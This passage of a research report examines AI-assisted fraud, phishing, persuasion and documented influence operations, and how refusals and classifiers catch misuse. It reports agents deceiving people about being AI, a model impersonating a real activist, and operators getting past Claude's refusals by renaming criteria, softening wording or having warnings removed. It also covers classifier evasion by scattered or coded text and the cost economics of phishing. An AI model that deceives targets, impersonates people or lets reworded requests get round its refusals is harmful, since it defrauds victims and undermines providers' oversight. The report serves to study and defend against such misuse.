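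The interviews suggest that most scam work is conversation. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with targets or built trust with them, following scripts and playbooks. The other 13% managed the business, laundered money, ran the technology and took over each victim to extract the money. The paper's abstract gives 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but the detailed staffing figures come from this one division.

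From late 2024, the researchers asked insiders specifically about AI, and all 34 said that workers used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Some described early trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. None reported an agent handling the whole trust-building stage alone.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an agent could do this in an experiment on WhatsApp. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an agent told to deny being an AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, while the surrounding software stored summaries of earlier days, delayed replies, added small typing errors and restarted the conversation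 after long silences. Both partners followed a seven-day agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but kept to friendship rather than romance. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

Those 22 rated the agent higher on overall trust, a combination of several questionnaires (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two partners equally, a gap that large would appear by chance in fewer than one study in a hundred. The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). It was weaker for reliability (p = 0.076) and could be chance by the usual standard of 0.05. Participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

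On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform. The agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

The comparison is weaker than it appears from these figures. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their ordinary work, while a real scammer may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. The agent also recommended a productivity app that it had already mentioned on day five, while the humans recommended a puzzle game under a different pretext. Unlike people approached by a stranger on a dating app, participants were required to chat with their partners for 15 minutes a day and had good reason to trust them, because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team.

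After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it also means that the chats contained enough clues for almost anyone who looked for them. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can pass as human for a week with people who have no reason to suspect one, but much weaker evidence that it would outdo a professional scammer.

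An ethics board approved the study's use of deception on the condition that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, allowed only text, scanned the messages for signs of anxiety or self-harm, and read the chats twice a day. Afterwards they told participants about the deception and offered to delete their data. They recorded no harm to participants and did not publish the agent's code. The study lasted only a week and ended with a request to install an app, because no ethics board would let researchers test how many people hand over their savings after three months.

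### Getting people to click

Phishing is easier to test on people because researchers can count clicks on a harmless link. Phishing emails trick the reader into opening a malicious page or giving up a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities, who were told to expect targeted marketing emails. An agent searched the web for each person in the AI groups and produced an accurate, sufficiently detailed profile in 88% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. In the fully automated group, 54% of people clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when humans lightly edited the AI emails and 12% for ordinary spam.

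Each group had only about 25 people, so the three successful kinds of email got 13 or 14 clicks each. A formatting accident also helped the human experts by expanding the link in 11 of their 24 emails. Of the people who received those 11 emails, 72% clicked. That leaves about five clicks from the other 13 recipients, or 38%.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger field experiment, found that personalised phishing emails worked better when a person wrote them. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. AI-personalised emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 24.2% for emails that a senior researcher personalised, spending seven minutes on each recipient. About 4% of recipients clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had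 written them.

In an experiment by Czybik and colleagues, personalising emails with AI somewhat less than doubled the click rate among comparable people. The researchers could personalise emails only for staff with information about them online, so the fair comparison is with the 600 such people who received generic emails, about 6% of whom clicked on average. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but most of their generic emails went to staff without public information.

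Differences in the experiments' conditions explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%. The German staff had received a warning and training material a week before the phishing began, whereas the American volunteers had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers their field of study. Czybik and colleagues also used small models that run on an attacker's own hardware, and they regard their result as a lower bound. They did have the university exempt their emails from its spam filter, but in a separate check the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

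More information about a target does not reliably improve a deceptive email. In the German study, the people with the longest profiles clicked significantly less often than the rest, apparently because the models lost the details when paraphrasing them. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to rate emails with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. Each of the three added layers of detail raised the odds that a worker would say they'd click by 28%, but convincingness rose by only 2.4 points out of 100. Details that matched the person's routine helped, while wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. The workers knew the emails were fake, so their answers are better evidence about which details look wrong than about how many people would click.

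Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, studied older adults because they are a frequent target of fraud. AI-written phishing emails compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers, or about 12 people. This does not show that older people are harder to fool than the volunteers who clicked 54% of the time, because the emails and the recruitment were different.

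The phishing papers that appeared in 2026 all used models from 2024 or early 2025, so they may understate how well current models can write phishing messages. They also tracked people only up to the click, so they don't show how often a scammer would get paid.

### What a paying victim costs

The value of an agent to a scammer depends on its cost and success rate together. The simplest conversation to price consists of a single email:

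cost per paying victim = cost of one email ÷ (share who click × share of clickers who pay)

Heiding and colleagues assume that a human expert needs 30 minutes to write a phishing email. At $2.25 an hour, their figure for the global average wage, plus a cent for sending, each email costs $1.14. An automated email costs $0.09, made up of five cents plus about a minute of someone's time. The click rate is 54% for both. Nobody has a credible figure for how many people who click then lose money, so Heiding and colleagues use 2.35%, the median rate at which clicks turn into revenue in legitimate online marketing.

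With these inputs, one email in 79 brings in a paying victim. The human spends $1.14 × 79, or about $89, per victim, and the agent about $7. Both make a profit if each victim pays $136, the industry estimate that the paper uses. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the inputs | Human | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $89 | $7 |
| 0.6% of clickers pay | $350 | $27 |
| 7.9% of clickers pay | $27 | $2 |
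| Average US wage, $34.55 an hour | $1,360 | $49 |
| Human needs 7 minutes, not 30 | $21 | $7 |
| Click rates from the German study (24.2% and 10.0%) | $200 | $37 |
| Agent's tool costs $16,120 to build, spread over 10,000 emails | $89 | $134 |

The share of clickers who pay strongly affects whether phishing is worthwhile, and it is the least certain input. It does not affect which method is cheaper, because it changes both costs in the same proportion. Even when human emails get more than twice as many clicks, the agent costs less than a fifth as much per victim.

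The agent costs more than a person writing emails by hand only when the cost of building the tool is included, so the comparison depends most on how many emails the scammer sends. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours of an engineer's time. If the person writing by hand earns a wage of $2.25, the agent becomes cheaper after about 15,400 emails. They report a break-even point of around 5,000, but the costs they list imply the higher number. A scammer who buys a finished tool, or has a coding agent write one, would break even much sooner.

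Agents may not be cheaper than people for long conversations. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that trafficked labour still cost less than access to a model, and a rough calculation makes this plausible. Fifteen minutes a day for a week is 1.75 hours, or $3.94 at the same wage. But compound workers manage dozens of chats at once, and if that time is split among just ten, each chat costs $0.39. The agent in the experiment won compliance about 2.5 times as often, so it could cost 2.5 times as much per chat, or about $1 for the week, and still break even. That $1 has to cover processing the persona, the summaries and the recent messages again for every reply. If the agent were no more persuasive than a real scammer, it would have to cost no more than $0.39 to break even.

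Falling model prices and police raids on the compounds will change this balance. The studio behind GTG-15001 had already handed most of its conversations to Claude by April 2026, although it sold access to the chats and didn't need to wait weeks for a payment.

### Changing opinions

Influence operations often need only to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models do this, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across conditions, the average shift in opinion was 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

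GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message from it, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, ahead of telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point. Political arguments apparently don't need personal details the way phishing emails do to look genuine.

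The models' claims were often inaccurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because in a separate test, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

The researchers also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In principle, an operator could copy this method to avoid the large providers' safeguards. But the second model in the experiment was a modified GPT-4o, so OpenAI could still have seen part of the traffic.

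*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and compared them with skilled people. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The researchers could not reliably rank any of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two studies above the AI.

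The AI's advantage over champion debaters came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it. A persona in a covert campaign would lose most of this advantage, because it has to pass as human and can't produce 300 words instantly. But an operator could still run as many chats at once as they can pay for, each as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

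One experiment in the 2026 series used real money. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Giving part of a small bonus to a real charity is very different from losing savings to fraud, but this is the best evidence here that a recent model can persuade people to give money.

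People were also poor at noticing when their partner was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation).

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The 2025 study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore have to keep reaching the same people to maintain its effect.

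Getting people to talk to an agent may be harder than persuading them once they do. The participants were paid volunteers, and in the 2026 experiments on opinion, half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. People on social media scroll past most political posts in seconds, and none of these experiments measured how many of them would stop to argue with a stranger.

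## Documented influence operations run with AI agents

An influence operation has to find its own audience, unlike the persuasion experiments, in which researchers paid people to stay in the conversation. Operators have used AI models to fill dozens of news sites, run a thousand fake accounts and hold conversations in a real activist's name, but few real people seem to have noticed most of the documented operations. Those that spread furthest usually reached people through a radio station, a state broadcaster or a news site that already had an audience.

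The most detailed evidence comes from nine cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 under codes beginning with "GTG". The operators include governments, state media, firms that sell influence to clients, an exiled opposition movement and one person in rural Bangladesh. OpenAI's reports from the same year describe more operations, but the model had a smaller role in most of them.

### Filling news sites and video channels

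The largest publisher among Anthropic's cases, GTG-54002, ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. A single Claude account supplied the text, and the network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

Every request to Claude specified a fixed data format, finished web formatting, an exact length, and three or four links to other articles on the site. A program could then publish the article without an editor, and the links helped the site rise in search rankings. Some articles were new and others were rewrites of real journalists' work. The agency had Claude rewrite one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, add a political angle to stories that had none, and move stories to unrelated countries without their original context. The articles ran under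 the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts.

The network's political positions changed depending on who was paying. Anthropic suspects that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it could not identify any customer. It describes a "heavy focus" on Congo, although the 318 articles it counted make up less than 4% of the output. The follower data are stronger evidence, because most of the personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first few weeks had ties to Congo, though these personas were also fake.

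GTG-54006 was a much smaller business. One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that used Claude to generate 15 headlines, three fake news stories and 15 image prompts per run. The known output is at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, the equivalent of 100 runs. Claude doesn't generate images, so the prompts probably went to another company's model. Other software turned the material into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead.

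The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator aimed them at rural supporters who read little and wanted them kept simple "so even village people understand". Anthropic found no evidence that the party ordered or paid for the work.

In both operations, ordinary code controlled the sequence of steps and the model filled in the text, so neither needed an agent in the strict sense. This was enough to automate almost everything between choosing a topic and publishing a video.

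### Running the fake accounts

An article on an unknown website needs someone to share it, so most operations also maintain fake social media accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the first commercial influence service that the company exposed, which used Claude to direct more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leaning. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, and wrote any comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and judged the pictures they produced.

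None of that content went viral. The accounts promoted moderate views and tried to maintain long-term contact with other users. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those people answered or whether any changed their minds.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company based in Istanbul, sold a platform (GTG-84005) for influencing Malaysian politics that controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before deploying it. It also used census data and millions of voter records to sort voters into Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies, so that clients could target divisions over race, religion and royalty. A fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse" rewrote local reporting and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming the source. The operators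 also invented dossiers against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

The company's dashboard let a user set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request, in support of the Malaysian prime minister, was for a million views on his account. The dashboards recorded view counts in the millions, but Anthropic could not verify them, and views generated by the platform itself do not measure any effect on voters. Claude refused some requests, including after it identified one document as political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued building.

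In the 2025 service, Claude made the decisions for each persona, while the Turkish company used Claude Code to write much of the software that controlled the accounts. Anthropic says Claude also helped run the company's network, but doesn't describe it choosing individual likes and comments. Such software can handle routine account work without a model, in which case the provider's records show the programming project more clearly than the daily campaign.

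### Standing instructions and memory files

A campaign with many writers has to keep them consistent, so operators have begun to put rules in their agents' memory files about which words to avoid, which sources to cite and what each persona believes.

The clearest example is GTG-84006, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and its political front. At least four of the people involved worked for the front's official media. They shared an agent platform named "Viktor", which gave each workspace its own long-term memory. Over time they added banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and advice on avoiding detection to this memory. One of them loaded the movement's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing material without a person directing each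 session. People still supervised the results, and drafts passed from correctors to managers and a committee.

The operators also used this agent to impersonate a real activist. They had it clone his Telegram account and read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, and they told it in Persian that it was now that person. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that an AI was involved. The impersonation accounts sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The operators analysed 51,944 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. They also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.

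An operator working alone, whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, used a similar method. In GTG-84002, a persona called "Deadshot" ran on a private platform with a master file that repeated the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide across hundreds of sessions. The operation had about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real one. It also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. In its summary of trends, Anthropic includes ghost-written testimony "delivered" in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience.

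People can distribute the same rules without an agent. In "Trolling Stone", a campaign that OpenAI exposed in February 2026, Russian speakers and a contractor in Pakistan defended an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. The contractor was told to post 20 times a day from each fake account and asked ChatGPT for help doing so. One of the Russian speakers had ChatGPT translate other instructions, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. A shared memory file makes most of this correspondence unnecessary. According to Anthropic, people who produced content under such a central setup did not need to coordinate or even know one another, and one operator was preparing a course on the method.

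Three Iranian state-aligned operations, which Anthropic groups as GTG-34001, used Claude to produce doctrine manuals, persona systems, databases of targets and schedules for amplifying posts. One official said the aim was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The operations worked in six languages and planned for 20. During Iran's 2026 war with the US and Israel, they attributed false claims to American research institutes, including Brookings and RAND.

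### One template for ministers and shops

A Kenyan operator, GTG-54004, used Claude to produce batches of 50 tweets meant to read like spontaneous comments from citizens. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator chose the topic, talking points and hashtags, and often supplied draft tweets. Claude made the tweets sound natural and formatted them for posting.

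Under the name "Elkins Marketer", the same person reused the template word for word to advertise retail brands. One promotion became a series of apparently unprompted tweets, with a link in every fifth tweet. Disguised advertising and disguised political messaging both need many short posts that seem to come from unconnected people, so a marketing business can add political clients without learning much new.

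Other evidence suggests a commercial market for influence operations. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had asked ChatGPT to help prepare offers to unnamed clients. The offers included running social media accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and sending an election interference team, apparently to Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI could not find activity on the ground that matched these offers.

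### The model as writer and office assistant

In most of the operations that OpenAI exposed in February and June 2026, people used ChatGPT to write, translate and plan, and did the rest themselves or with other software. In a campaign OpenAI calls "No Bell", a user who was probably in Russia wrote long articles about African politics, and a manager sent the user edits in Russian. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

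OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably came from China. In "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. In "Tech and Tariffs", they requested cartoons about American trade policy that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Both groups had ChatGPT polish their work reports. The first group also requested code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, which was the closest either group came to having the model help run accounts.

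CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it wants to build data centres. But OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda caused American opposition to them, and it found no sign that either campaign had spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked for help wording a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports describe hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open models running on local computers, so OpenAI was seeing reports from a much larger organisation.

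Claude was already choosing actions for fake accounts in early 2025, and people were still asking ChatGPT for batches of comments in 2026, so these cases don't show a steady progression from writing aid to autonomous agent. The persistent files and the use of models to set up a campaign's software and administration are newer. Because Anthropic chose its cases for their novelty, the contrast between the two companies doesn't show that Claude attracts more advanced operators.

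### Borrowing an established audience

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui (GTG-04001). The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had created and funded the station in 2017. The operator supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts that seemed to come from local journalists. The operators also obtained airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian state training programme for journalists.

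Claude also helped manage the staff. It wrote contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and a procedure for dismissing people after three strikes. The operator scored employees' articles against political criteria and asked Claude whom to keep. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

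In GTG-24015, four people used Claude as a sub-editor for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had it turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated the stories, so they would look independently confirmed to a reader who checked several. The same person spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. In one of these operations, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

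An employee of another Russian state outlet used Claude for captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one piece went on air. The published items that Anthropic traced to Claude ranged from that broadcast to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output involved Claude. The outlets already had audiences and would have broadcast something else without Claude.

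Operators without their own broadcaster can try to place articles in other people's publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian campaign called "Bogus Bylines", in which seven invented journalists offered editors articles about the US-Iran war. Antoniuk reported that nearly 100 of the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) adds that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

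The count of placements also mixes different kinds of success. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the outlets. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. At Daily Kos, an American political site, the persona posted in a community section that anyone can join, where staff don't review posts before they appear.

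The other operation in OpenAI's October report, "Dark Clark", was Russian and reached further than any OpenAI had seen before, although its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. It was behind the Latin American research centre that hired local people without telling them whom they worked for. The operators say they once impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish report followed, and then a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera. The campaign depended on the schools' trust in a letter that appeared to come from the authorities, and on a historical quarrel that AI had not created.

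### Output against reach

Both companies measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, material appears on several platforms, but real people show little sign of passing it on. In Category Three, it appears on several platforms and reaches some real communities, and in Category Four, mainstream media carry it. In Category Five, prominent people such as politicians respond to it or repeat it, and in Category Six, it affects policy or leads to violence.

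The table lists the 2026 cases from lowest to highest rating. Cases with a GTG code are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's.

| Operation | Output | Reach that investigators found | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-54004, Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | None outside its own network | One |
| Tech and Tariffs | Short comments, cartoons | Little or no engagement | One |
| GTG-54002, 70 news sites | 8,913 articles | Little engagement | Two |
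| GTG-84005, Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts, a news site | No spread to real communities | Two |
| GTG-84006, MEK | Live chats, profiles, Instagram networks | Its own media and amplifier accounts | Two |
| GTG-54006, Bangladesh | 300 stories, 1,500 headlines | Videos on several channels | Three |
| GTG-34001, Iran | Doctrine, posts in six languages | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | Three |
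| GTG-84002, UAE | About 300 accounts, dossiers, testimony | Several platforms | Three |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Few views, 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Three (low) |
| Fish Food, Rybar | Posts and comments | 57 to 150,000 views for one batch | Three (high) |
| Trolling Stone | Articles, comments | Single-digit reactions, regional news sites | Four (low) |
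| No Bell | 53 articles under one byline | African news sites | Four (low) |
| Bogus Bylines | Nearly 100 articles | About a dozen outlets, few reactions | Four |
| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | Daily radio content | FM radio, local news outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports, some fakes | Official denials, a politician's response | Five |
| GTG-24015, Russian state media | Articles, captions, scripts | From about 2,000 views to broadcast | None given |

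An operation's rating has little to do with how much it produces. The network with 8,913 articles is in Category Two, while the operation in Category Five used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. CyberScoop reports ratings of One and Two for the two Chinese campaigns of June 2026, but OpenAI's report mentions only Category One, so Data Center Bandwagon may be the one rated Two.

The scale records the kinds of places a story reached, not the number of people who read it. Trolling Stone reached Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles, even though a typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. Fish Food stayed in Category Three even though one of its tweets had more than 150,000 views. An official denial, which helped Dark Clark reach Category Five, is also a poor measure of audience size. During protests in Bolivia, the operators released fake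 audio in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. A government would have reason to deny such a claim quickly even if few people had heard it.

The companies' judgements aren't entirely consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. By the standard Anthropic applied to the 70 news sites, the operation would be in Category Two. Johnson describes the campaigns rated Four and Five in October as the first high-impact ones OpenAI had reported, but OpenAI had already put two campaigns at the low end of Category Four in February. A difference of one category between two operations is therefore weak evidence that one had more impact.

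### More volume, or an effect nobody has measured

One explanation for these results is that AI gives operators more material but not a larger audience. The best evidence comes from a single prompt in Fish Food. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, for an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for an account with more than 600,000 followers. The same prompt produced all the tweets, so the accounts' existing popularity probably explains most of the difference. One batch is a small sample, though, and views don't show whether the tweets persuaded anyone.

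Anthropic linked the Central African radio campaign to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence business, and OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark's operators also had ties to Politology. If both links are right, an organisation with years of experience, money and local contacts was behind the most far-reaching rated Russian case from each company. OpenAI said its two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In May 2024, when models were much weaker, none of the five operations it exposed scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Ratings have risen since, but so have the number and variety of cases, and the highest-rated operations relied on placement in real media.

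AI may still help with that placement. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranian writers language authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which they would have struggled to produce a few years ago. On this view, a model increases an article's audience indirectly, by helping it get past an editor. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt similarly sees AI "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign influence work in the case of the Burke Institute.

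The other explanation is that investigators see these campaigns too early, or look for the wrong effects. Anthropic stopped the 70 news sites before they could build a real audience. Social media platforms also interrupt campaigns. The user behind the operation against Takaichi reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Among the surviving posts that OpenAI found, the most popular YouTube video had four views and the most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108, but nobody knows what the removed accounts would have achieved.

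Operators also say they are being patient, and the Data Center Bandwagon group's plans for Facebook called for believable everyday personas, long-lived accounts and backups. A fake account that discusses recipes for a year looks like a failure until its owner uses it. A count of likes excludes private conversations and readers who find a fake news site through a search engine, where LKM's articles were built to rank well. The MEK operation is in Category Two, but impersonating an activist to people inside Iran, and keeping files on their politics and arrests, could seriously harm a few dozen of them without ever trending.

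Long-running operations have had unimpressive results so far. A Russian-origin operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" was already active in October 2024. By August 2025, its main African account on X had 172 followers, and no post had more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos did better, averaging 5,100 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them. Bogus Bylines had articles published from July 2025 to October 2026. Its invented journalists gained more placements over those fifteen months, but apparently few readers responded.

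Follower counts can make an operation look more established than it is. An account called "Focus Lens News" had 17,000 followers, but it was created under another name in 2014, tweeted for three days and then posted nothing for almost ten years. OpenAI thinks somebody had probably compromised and repurposed it, in which case the followers had chosen to follow its previous owner.

The evidence favours the first explanation for public reach. It doesn't favour either explanation for private persuasion or slow changes in opinion, because none of the investigators measured people's beliefs before and after they saw the material. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, while accepting that AI can improve the quantity and quality of such campaigns. The persuasion experiments show that a model can change people's minds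 in conversation, but most of these operations posted text rather than conversing with people.

Low reach may not discourage the operators, since many of them work for a client or a superior who sees only the reports. OpenAI thought Trolling Stone was designed more to give the appearance of engagement than to generate it. The Malaysian platform showed manufactured views on a dashboard. The Russians behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT to report their successes to their bosses, and took credit for some events they had not caused.

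## What checks on individual requests catch and miss

A provider has its first chance to stop a campaign when a request reaches the model. The model may refuse the request, or a separate program called a classifier may block it. Both are good at stopping requests that are dangerous whoever makes them. But scams and influence operations consist largely of requests that are harmful only in context, such as translating a message or rewriting an article.

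### How refusals and classifiers work

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it many harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. The model therefore generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply, based on all the text it is given, including any standing instructions. A cover story that changes how the model interprets a request can also change whether it refuses.

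A classifier is a second model that scores text for harm. The provider can adjust its threshold without retraining the main model. Anthropic trains its "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, called a constitution, about what to allow and block. The original 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

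Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for prompts and answers. A harmful question scattered through a longer text could get past the prompt classifier, and an answer in coded language could get past the answer classifier. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the answer in the context of that prompt as the model writes it.

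To reduce computation, the production version works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing. It checks every exchange with almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, to decide whether to block the exchange. The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some computing time but don't by themselves block anyone.

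The researchers paid people to attack four versions of the system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
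| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design is clearly cheaper to run, but it is less certain that it is more secure. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four vulnerabilities. They found one in the newer design, and the difference could be partly luck. Its refusal rate also improved less than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, because the rebuilt older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

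The production system flagged one request in 2,000 over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate is at most about one in 2,000. The system's recall on real traffic is unknown.

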